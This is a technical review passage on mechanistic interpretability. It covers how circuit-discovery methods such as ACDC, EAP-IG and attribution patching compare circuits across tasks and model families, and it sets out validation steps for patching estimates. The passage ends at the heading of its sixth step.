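Two circuits can contain different edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", and must predict "D". They made four versions, each using words from a different frequency range in Pythia's training data, plus a mixed version, and found three circuits for each version in each of five models. Most of these 75 circuits do the task well, and in the four larger models they retain at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

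| Model | Share of edges kept | Overlap, same frequency | Overlap, different frequencies | Expected overlap of random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for rare and common words have an overlap of 0.37, while circuits for words of the same frequency overlap only slightly more, at 0.39. The difference is statistically significant, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but it is very small compared with the variation between runs. The overlap of 0.37 on its own therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

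Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges that differ between versions have different functions. They started with the edges common to all five versions and added those that appeared in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the additional edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the version they came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five versions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest.

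In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words reach 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with more common words reach only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger number of edges in the circuits for rarer words. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, edges again transferred well between frequencies. However, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the accuracy gap reversed in four of the five models.

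They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from memory, depending on the first token. In six of these models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLP layers damaged only the recall. Circuits for the two behaviours had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same behaviour. The edges specific to one behaviour didn't help with the other.

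The EAP-IG results support the main conclusion, but its circuits were much less accurate than ACDC's, at 2–24% compared with 42–96% for the same number of edges. Even when enlarged, the EAP-IG circuits scored at most about 5 points higher on the word frequency they came from than on the others.

How a circuit is tested can hide such differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, including edges that the method did not select. Two circuits with the same components but different edges would then get identical scores. When a circuit contained only the edges common to all versions, adding its components' other outgoing edges raised accuracy by 22 points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B.

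However, different circuits don't always share a mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used EAP-IG to compare variants of the same task, such as IOI with two or three people, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if its faithfulness fell short by more than the variation between bootstrap samples of the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

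Overlap predicted poorly which pairs would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed in both. Finding out whether two circuits do the same thing therefore requires testing each on the other's prompts.

### Stable results that are wrong

Repeated runs can reveal random variation, but not an error that is the same every time. In the earlier sigmoid example, EAP estimates an effect of −0.15 on a prompt where the exact effect is −4.98. If every prompt moved the component between the same two values, EAP would give the same wrong estimate however many prompts were used, and the component would never enter the circuit.

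Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for subject-verb agreement are stable but inaccurate. Their average overlap across new datasets is 0.80, among the highest in Llama, but their predictions differ from the full model's on 77% of prompts.

A stable, faithful circuit can still be misleading. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG in Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of arithmetic prompts and questions about which object is in a given box. The combined circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. They also found a circuit for each task separately. The arithmetic circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the box task, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on the box task and 0.12 on arithmetic. About 98% of the combined circuit's edges appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so it seems to be two mechanisms joined together. Bootstrap samples of the same mixture would probably give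 a similar combined circuit every time.

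## Comparisons of circuits between families

The Jaccard index can't compare circuits from different families, because head 5 of layer 9 in Llama has no counterpart in Gemma. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and two models may not have the same number of layers. Researchers therefore have to decide what would count as the same circuit before they say that two families have different ones.

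Researchers have found some large differences between families. Most of these could also come from the baseline, the training data, or how much of the model each intervention removed, so they are weak evidence about architecture.

### Ways to match circuits

| What to compare | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | The top head is in layer 24 of 36 in one model (0.67) and layer 15 of 32 in another (0.47) | Models spread the same steps over their layers in the same proportions |
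| Functional role | Both models have heads that copy the right name to the output | A test for the role that works in one model also works in the other |
| Share of edges needed for a given faithfulness | One model needs 2% of its edges, the other 5% | An edge is the same kind of unit in both models, and the rankings are equally accurate |
| Concentration of effect | The top head has 40% of the total effect in one model and 10% in the other | A "head" is an equally large part of both models |

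The share of edges also depends on model size. In the copying task from the previous section, it fell from 31% in Pythia-70M to 3% in Pythia-1.4B, so a small model from one family will usually seem to have a more diffuse circuit than a large model from another.

A more direct option is to match individual heads by their attention weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* for copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention weights, averaged over 100 prompts. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the best matches had an average similarity of about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. Two families can therefore differ this much in their middle layers for reasons unrelated to architecture.

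Matching heads in this way is harder across families. Attention weights can only be compared directly if both models split the prompt into the same tokens. A close match is also more likely to occur by chance in a layer of 32 heads than in a layer of eight.

*Towards Universality* (2024) matched learned features instead of heads, and found that most features were similar in a transformer and in Mamba, a different type of language model. The paper acknowledges that its method finds only a subset of each model's features, so the rest might differ more.

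### What counts as one component

With grouped-query attention, patching a key or value affects several query heads, so *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches the outputs of individual query heads instead.

Whether heads are patched individually or as a group can change which ones seem to matter. In Mistral-7B, where four query heads share each set of keys and values, *A Implies B* (2024) found a group in layer 9 whose heads had only modest effects when patched one at a time but a large effect when all four were patched together. *A Implies B* suggests that the other heads in a group can do a similar job and outweigh the one patched.

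Grouping also changes the number of edges. The software library TransformerLens stores one set of keys and values per group, but its *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* shows a setting that gives each query head its own copy of the keys. If the values are copied too, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 96 query, key and value inputs instead of 48. The number of edges in a 1% circuit therefore depends on the setting, even though the model is the same.

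Gated MLPs cause a similar problem for neurons, since a neuron's output is the product of two factors, and one can patch either factor or the product. Suppose the factors are 2 and 3 on the clean prompt and 1 and 1 on the corrupted one. Patching the first factor lowers the output from 6 to 3, patching the second lowers it to 2, and patching the product lowers it to 1. The product is the closest equivalent of a GPT-2 neuron because it is the input to the MLP's final matrix.

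Coding mistakes can also cause an ablation to remove something other than the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found code that zeroed a slice of the attention sublayer's output after the model had mixed the heads together. In GPT-2 small, the resulting scores were almost uncorrelated with those from zeroing real heads (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

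### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that attention type predicts circuit concentration better than model size does. The study compares three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Its interventions are exact, with zero as the baseline, so gradient errors can't explain the results.

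Venkatesh used three tasks: IOI, factual recall, and induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt). For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads and removed them one at a time until the model lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many heads were removed. Factual recall has two sets of facts, those the model knows and those all three models in its family know.

| Model | Heads in total | Query heads per removal | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family shares |
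|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen needs fewer removals in almost every comparison, but each removal in Qwen zeroes a set of values shared by six or seven query heads, while each removal in Pythia zeroes one head. Those six or seven heads are half of the heads in a layer in the two smaller Qwen models and a quarter in the largest. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) avoided removing different numbers of heads from different models because this would put them on an "unequal footing".

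Counting query heads instead reverses the result on IOI, where Pythia loses 80% of its performance after two to five heads and Qwen after six or seven. On induction, the six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could cover up to 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The number for Qwen depends on how many removals share a group.

Venkatesh's list of the top five IOI heads supports this reading. In each Qwen model, all five belong to a single group of heads that share one set of values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, they are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, where heads 6 to 11 form one group. The five entries for each Qwen model are therefore probably measurements of the same intervention.

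Factual recall is the best evidence for a real difference between the families. Even when circuit size is counted in query heads, Qwen needs only six or seven, while Pythia needs between 36 and 135 in five of its six results. However, Venkatesh gave Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer, so the prompts differ as well as the models.

#### A circuit or a general-purpose component?

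In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, a single set of values in layer 0 is the most important for both IOI and factual recall, though the set differs between the models. These two tasks have little in common, so removing the set may damage the model's processing of any prompt.

As a control, Venkatesh removed heads from other layers, which did no damage. This shows that layer 0 matters, but not that the removed heads form a circuit for the task. A better control would be to remove other heads from layer 0 and test the same removal on an unrelated task.

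Two other studies suggest that early layers are often a problem for this kind of test. Huang zeroed each head in GPT-2 small on a copying task, and four of the five most important heads were in the first two layers, although GPT-2 doesn't use grouped-query attention. Removing them had a much larger effect than removing random heads, but Huang found no robust evidence that the effect was specific to copying. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested OLMo 1B on continuing sequences such as the days of the week. Replacing five random heads in the same early layer with their mean outputs lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points on average.

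Zeroing half the heads in layer 0 of Pythia-1.4B might be as destructive as it is in Qwen, but Venkatesh did not test this.

#### Are Qwen's circuits more stable?

Venkatesh also concludes that Qwen's circuits are more stable, because the top heads are the same for both sets of facts, while Pythia's change. But the two sets overlap much more for Qwen. The 230 facts that all three Qwen models know make up 70–86% of what each one knows. For Pythia, the 84 shared facts make up only 24% of what the 6.9B model knows and 32% for the 1.4B model. In Pythia-160M, where they make up 92%, the number of removals doesn't change either.

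Another claim is that factual recall in Qwen goes through a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which it depends on a single head. The text reports that the smallest model needs eight removals, but the results table lists one. If the table is right, the most important head moves from layer 4 to layer 0, but the circuit doesn't become more concentrated. Three model sizes are also too few to tell a sudden transition from a gradual one.

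#### Other differences between Pythia and Qwen

Even if the difference in concentration is real, the comparison can't show that attention type causes it. Qwen also has RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, gated instead of plain MLPs, and sublayers that run in sequence instead of in parallel. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and that isolating the effect would require matched models. Testing six models doesn't help much because they come from only two families, so all these differences coincide with the difference in attention type.

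### Other models with grouped-query attention

If grouped-query attention were enough to concentrate circuits, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 should have concentrated circuits too. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compares these two models with four Qwen models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". All six models answer at least 98% of the questions correctly. The study patches clean activations into a run on a corrupted prompt, in which the two numbers are swapped, so it also measures exact effects.

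The paper concludes that a few heads compute the answer in Qwen, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads. The table shows the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean results that the top two heads restore. The last column gives the top head's effect divided by the sum of the ten largest effects.

| Model | Top head (layer, head) | Relative depth | Effect of top head | Effect of second head | Top head's share of top ten |
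|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17, 1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24, 5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22, 5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18, 15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15, 4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25, 8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 16% |

These numbers support the conclusion for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's top head has a larger effect than the top head of Qwen2.5-7B, the Qwen model closest to it in size, and stands out more from the other heads.

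The claim that Llama is different therefore depends on another test. Bhardia and colleagues projected each layer's residual stream onto the two directions in which it varies most, and checked whether prompts with the answer "yes" separated from those with the answer "no". In the Qwen models, they separated only after the layer with the top head. In Llama, they separated by layer 13, two layers before the top head. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the top head.

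The answer could still be present earlier in Qwen, in a direction that varies less. A classifier trained on the whole residual stream would be a better test. The models also tokenize the prompts differently. Qwen and Gemma split a four-digit number into four tokens, but the token positions show that Llama splits it into two, so patching the first token in Llama replaces several digits at once.

The Qwen models also differ from one another. Bhardia and colleagues traced how heads affect each other by patching single connections, but only in Qwen. The strongest connection restores 40% of the gap in Qwen3-1.7B, 15% in Qwen2.5-3B, 6% in Qwen2.5-7B and 2% in Qwen3-4B.

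Circuits can also be more concentrated for some tasks than for others. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies prompts that push a model towards a wrong answer, for example by adding "I think the answer is B". It ranks heads by exact patching and then patches the top eight together, mostly on new prompts. This reversed 69–92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

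On this task, a few heads account for most of the effect in Llama and Gemma as well. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect is spread over more heads than in the other Qwen2.5 model. Both Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, so it can't explain the difference between them.

### The same role in different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits by functional role in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It used a gradient-based method, EAP-IG, to find the smallest circuit that kept 80% of a model's performance, then used exact patching of specific paths to check what the heads did.

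Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began to copy the right name in the IOI task after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, while other heads took over. But the overall algorithm stayed the same. The heads that copy the right name and those that suppress the wrong one accounted for over 70% of the effect that Tigges and colleagues measured at that step, in models with at least 160 million parameters.

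Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. These correlations come from only about six model sizes, and one at least as strong as the 0.72 on IOI would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Tigges and colleagues counted the components in each circuit, not their share of the model. Pythia-2.8B has about 20 times as many heads and MLP layers as Pythia-70M, so its circuit could have more components and still be a smaller part of the model.

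All of these models share an architecture and training data, so the results don't show whether roles carry over between families. Xu tested this with Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is similar to OLMo, but each of its MLP layers contains 64 separate networks and uses eight of them per token. Xu used only prompt words that are single tokens in all three models.

Xu grouped heads by where they attend, then used an exact intervention, replacing each group's outputs with their means. The table shows the resulting change in IOI accuracy in percentage points.

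| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Continue repeated sequences | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the wrong name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. Training data alone doesn't explain this, because OLMo and OLMoE differ even though they were trained on similar data.

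However, measuring accuracy exaggerates the difference. Removing the heads that attend to the wrong name barely changes OLMoE's accuracy, but it reduces the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore favor the right name in all three models, although in OLMoE the right name usually still has the higher logit without them.

Attention patterns may also be a poor guide to a head's role. In Pythia 1B, removing the heads that attend most to the right name improves accuracy, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that name-copying heads were central to the task in Pythia. They also required a head to behave like a name-copying head in a separate test and to make the model worse at the task when removed. A comparison between families could be wrong for the same reason if a type of head attends to the same words in both models but uses them differently.

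### Isolating the effect of attention type

Testing whether grouped-query attention concentrates circuits would require training two sets of models that differ only in the number of key-value heads per layer. The training data and its order, the tokeniser, the normalisation, the MLPs, and the numbers of layers and query heads would stay the same. Each set would need several models with different random starting weights, because models with the same design also differ. The results would show that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits only if concentration differed more between the two sets than within each set.

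The interventions would also have to match across both sets of models. One test would remove single query heads. Another would remove groups of query heads of the same size, chosen arbitrarily in the models whose heads don't share keys and values. If Qwen's circuits look concentrated only because each removal takes out more heads, the difference should disappear in both tests.

Training many models from scratch takes a lot of compute. *GQA* (2023), which introduced grouped-query attention, describes a way to make a grouped-query model from an existing one with less compute. It averages the key and value weight matrices within each group of heads, then trains the model a little more with the original recipe. For a fair comparison, the original model would need the same amount of extra training. The converted model might also keep much of the original's circuit, so finding no difference between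 the two would be weaker evidence than finding none between models trained from scratch.

Existing models allow only partial comparisons. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first Gemma models, describes a 2B model in which eight query heads share one set of keys and values, and a 7B model in which each of 16 heads has its own. Both have RMSNorm and gated MLPs. But if the 2B model had the more concentrated circuit, the reason could be its smaller size rather than its shared keys and values.

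*PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten training runs for each of five Pythia sizes. Comparing runs of the same size would at least show how much concentration varies when the architecture stays the same.

### Differences due to the baseline or the estimates

In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran EAP-IG on six model families and kept the top 70% of each model's components. They tested each circuit twice, replacing the remaining 30% with corrupted activations in one test and with zeros in the other. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness.

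| Model | IOI, corrupted | IOI, zero | Year completion, corrupted | Year completion, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Gemma's IOI circuit seems far worse than Qwen's when activations are replaced with zeros, even though EAP-IG selected the same share of components in both. The families look almost the same when activations are replaced with corrupted ones instead. Gemma also moves from last place on IOI to third on year completion, so the gap doesn't show that EAP-IG generally works badly on Gemma.

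Gradient-based methods can create a difference between families even with the same baseline. Suppose five heads have identical exact effects in two models, but saturated attention makes the estimates too small for four of them in model B:

| Head | Exact effect in both models | Estimate in model A | Estimate in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
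| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Top head's share of the total | 33% | 33% | 71% |

The estimated effects make Model B seem to depend mainly on one head, although the two circuits are equally concentrated. Such uneven estimation errors are plausible because the correlation between estimated and exact effects for attention outputs ranges from 0.98 in Pythia-70M to 0.40 in Qwen2-7B.

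Errors can also make a circuit look more diffuse. One badly underestimated edge is enough, since the circuit has to grow until it includes that edge.

*Beyond Patching* reports a difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M that may come from its method. The paper uses SCA, a gradient-based method, to look for heads that many tasks share. SCA placed these heads in the early layers of GPT-2 small, but mainly in layers 9 and 10 of 12 in Pythia-160M, where it assigned no head in layers 0 to 4 to any task. However, ablating the nine shared heads in Pythia had no significant effect on any task, and the gradients were noisier in Pythia than in GPT-2 small.

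Exact patching of the leading heads in both models would show whether errors in those heads' estimates caused the apparent difference. In the example with five heads, it would give effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for the top four heads in each model, and the difference would disappear. The researcher should also patch some low-ranked heads, in case an important one has an estimate near zero in only one of the models.

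## Tests to run before using a method on a new family

With short prompts, a researcher can test attribution patching on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B in well under an hour of GPU time. No single published protocol seems to cover all the failures described so far, but six steps taken from separate papers catch most of them. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) gives a good example of how to check a task and its metric, and *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to check the patching code.

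| Step | Failure it catches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the model's own output | Code that omits a normalisation step or treats shared keys as separate | Xu and colleagues for the principle; the checks for Gemma 2 and Llama are inference |
| 2. Check the task, the tokens and the metric | A circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have | Owusu and colleagues |
| 3. Compare estimates with exact effects | Large errors in one layer or type of component | Zhang and Wang; the number of prompts is inference |
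| 4. Search for missed components | Important components with estimates near zero | Kramár and colleagues; the random sample of neurons is inference |
| 5. Flag and correct doubtful estimates | Errors that remain among the components not yet checked | Zhang and Wang; Zhang and colleagues; patching the flagged components exactly is inference |
| 6. Test the circuit as a whole | A circuit no better than chance, or specific to one sample | Owusu and colleagues; the number of random circuits is inference |

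### Step 1: Reproduce the model's own output

Patching code usually rebuilds the model as a graph of components. A mistake in the graph can make both the estimates and the "exact" effects wrong, so comparing the two may not reveal it. Three quick checks can:

- **Add everything up.** Sum the embedding, every component's output and any bias terms, apply the final normalisation, and compare the logits with those of the unmodified model. In Gemma 2, the sum will be wrong unless each head's output also goes through the layer's extra normalisation step.
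- **Patch everything.** Replace every component's output, including the embedding, with its corrupted value. The logits should match those of the corrupted prompt.
- **Patch one shared key.** In Llama-3.1-8B, this should change the outputs of no heads in the same layer except the four that share the key. Patching one query should change only one head.

Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison over the model's whole vocabulary. They also checked that the model returned to its original state after each intervention, since a leftover patch would affect every later measurement.

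The gradient code needs its own test, which can use a linear model because attribution patching should be exact there. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran this test on integrated gradients, which should also be exact on a linear model, and found a deviation of less than 0.001%.

Rounding can matter when effects are small. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final logits at higher precision, Guided-AP's advantage on IOI in Gemma-2-9B fell from 17% to about 10%. Running the tests in 32-bit precision is safest, even if the model normally runs in 16-bit.

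### Step 2: Check the task, the tokens and the metric

For tasks with a right answer, the 75% accuracy cut-off from the 2025 shared task is a sensible minimum. One should also print the tokens of every prompt pair, because a pair that lines up in one family may not in another.

Owusu and colleagues had a harder case because they were studying anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a numerical estimate towards it. They used 100 questions with nine lettered answers each, and put a low or high number in an opening sentence about a slot machine. For the control prompt, they replaced the number with a string of Xs that had the same token count in the model under test.

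Their metric is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matches the irrelevant number. Before looking for circuits, they checked that the irrelevant numbers shifted the model's answers and that the metric changed most on the questions where the answers shifted most.

| Model | Both numbers shift the answer as expected, 2 options | Same, 9 options | Correlation of metric with shift, low number | Same, high number |
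|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 93% | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 2% | 66% | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 85% | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 38% | 58% | 0.34 | 0.18 |

With two options, low numbers raised the average answer of the instruction-tuned Qwen model and high numbers lowered it, which is the opposite of anchoring. The base Llama model behaved as expected with either two or nine options. Testing the two-option version only on the Llama model would not have revealed that it fails on Qwen.

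In the instruction-tuned Llama, the metric correlates only weakly (0.18) with the effect of high numbers. EAP-IG still found circuits in that model that reproduced the metric very well, with a CPR of 0.95 on a version of the score that can't exceed 1. A faithful circuit is therefore not evidence that the metric measures the right behaviour.

### Step 3: Compare estimates with exact effects

The comparison should cover every type of component the researcher plans to score, because errors differ widely between types. For Llama-3.1-8B, patching all 1,024 heads on 50 prompt pairs takes 51,200 forward passes, and patching the 32 whole MLP layers takes another 1,600. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of heads on Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds, using an Nvidia H100 GPU. At that rate, patching all of Llama's heads would take about seven and a half minutes. Longer prompts take more time,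 and Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed 97 minutes for the same heads on their slowest task.

Once the exact effects of the heads are available, the estimates for those heads on that task are no longer needed. Comparing the two shows whether to trust attribution patching where exact patching would take too long, such as on edges, on neurons or on many more tasks. Good results on heads are only weak evidence about neurons, so Step 4 tests neurons separately.

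Tests should also report results by layer. On IOI in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that their reliability score, which is high when an estimate is doubtful, peaked in layers 11 to 15, which contain the IOI circuit. An average over all 24 layers would understate how doubtful the estimates are in those layers, where accuracy matters most.

Fifty pairs should be enough to measure the overall error. In the two models Zhang and Wang checked, the measured benefit of their correction stabilized after 10 to 15 prompts. The average effect of a single head is less certain. If its standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, as Méloux and colleagues often found for edges, 50 pairs give a standard error of 7% of the mean, so two heads with similar effects could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

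### Step 4: Search for missed components

Exact patching of the top-ranked components exposes false alarms, but not important components that rank low. Kramár and colleagues designed a test for these:

1. Rank the components with AtP\* and set aside the top K.
2. Draw a random subset of the rest and patch the whole subset at once on a random prompt pair.
3. Repeat many times with new subsets.
4. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
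5. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the size of each difference, and take the largest limit.

Suppose subsets with a certain neuron have an average effect of 0.30, subsets without it average 0.28, and the standard error of the difference is 0.02. The one-sided 95% upper limit for this neuron is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.053. If no other component has a higher limit, one can be 95% confident that AtP\* has missed nothing with an effect above 0.053.

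The test is efficient because every run gives information about every remaining component. Kramár and colleagues tried it on Pythia-12B after setting aside the top 1,024 components. In one case, the limit fell fairly quickly to the true effect of the largest component AtP\* had missed. In the other, AtP\* had missed nothing large, and the limit kept falling as they added runs.

The test assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up, which isn't true of backup heads. The limit also falls slowly when there are many components, because some will show large differences by chance. Among 450,000 neurons with no effect, the largest difference would be nearly five standard errors from zero.

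#### Sampling Llama's neurons

A simpler test is to patch a random sample of the components that attribution patching ranks low. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so patching all of them on 50 pairs would take 22.9 million forward passes. Gemma-2-9B has the same number of neurons per layer, and Zhang and colleagues needed between 53 and 125 seconds to patch one of its layers on one prompt, depending on the task. At that speed, patching Llama's 32 layers on all 50 pairs would take 24 to 56 hours on a single Nvidia L40S GPU. Patching every neuron is therefore possible for one important task but too slow for routine use.

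Suppose a researcher patches 300 random neurons that attribution patching didn't flag, and none has a large effect. The researcher needs to define "large" before the test, for example as at least the size of the tenth-largest effect found so far. If 1% of the unflagged neurons had large effects, a sample of 300 would miss them all with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is at most about 1%.

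But 1% of Llama's neurons is about 4,600, far more than most circuits would contain. A sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to about 460. Ruling out even ten missed neurons would require patching about a quarter of the model's neurons. The original sample also shows very little about any one layer, because with nine neurons from each, up to 28% of a layer's neurons could have large effects without any appearing in the sample.

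The random sample is therefore better at showing that a method is bad than at confirming that it is good. A single large effect among the 300 sampled neurons would suggest that attribution patching has missed roughly 1,500 neurons. The AtP\* test is better for ruling out a few large misses because it limits the size of the largest missed effect, while the sample only limits the number of large effects missed.

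### Step 5: Flag and correct doubtful estimates

Zhang and Wang's Screen–Flag–Fix routine estimates every component's effect, flags the components with a high reliability score, and applies the second-order correction only to those. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads with a score of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all heads, using 28% of the compute.

The results are less impressive in three other models, where Zhang and Wang used a threshold of 0.3:

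| Model | Components flagged | Reduction in median error, correcting only these | Reduction, correcting every head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 30% | 90% |

Part of the difference arises because the GPT-2 result uses the error on the five most important heads, whereas a median mostly reflects components that the routine doesn't correct. The higher threshold also means fewer corrections. Still, one shouldn't expect 97% on a new model.

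The 28% figure also seems to leave out the cost of the reliability scores, which take as much compute as the correction itself.

Patching the flagged components exactly is usually better than computing Hessian-vector products for them. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because they ran the exact measurements in batches and the products one at a time.

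Computing the estimates twice, once with the gradient at the clean prompt and once with the gradient at the corrupted one, might flag components with less compute. It takes one extra backward pass for all components together. In the earlier sigmoid example, the two estimates were −0.15 and −15, which is a clear warning. They would disagree just as much in the direction where the reliability score was zero. Nobody seems to have tested whether this flags errors in real models.

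#### Guided-AP

Most components will still have only an estimate, which Guided-AP (October 2026) can improve. For each prompt in their main tests of the method, Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of 256 neurons per layer. They sorted the neurons by estimated effect, split them into eight equal groups, and chose eight at random from each group. They used these 64 neurons to calculate the median error. The other 192 were those with the largest estimates among the remaining neurons.

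The table shows how much lower the average error was than with the same running time spent measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates.

| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual recall | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The improvement holds in both families, although the results for Qwen3-32B come from only 10 to 40 prompts per task. The neurons used to calculate the median error must be selected at random. When Zhang and colleagues used the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine cases.

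Guided-AP doesn't help much with finding the most important neurons. On Gemma-2-9B, both Guided-AP and plain attribution patching found nearly all of the top ten, and plain attribution patching had a total error of only 1.4–1.8% of the total effect. Guided-AP is more useful when the sizes of many small effects matter.

The version of Guided-AP that learns from earlier prompts usually needed thousands of prompts before the benefit of learning outweighed the compute it took. On 100 prompts, using that compute for more exact measurements was always better, so this version is not worth using for a test with 50 pairs.

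### Step 6: Test the circuit as a whole

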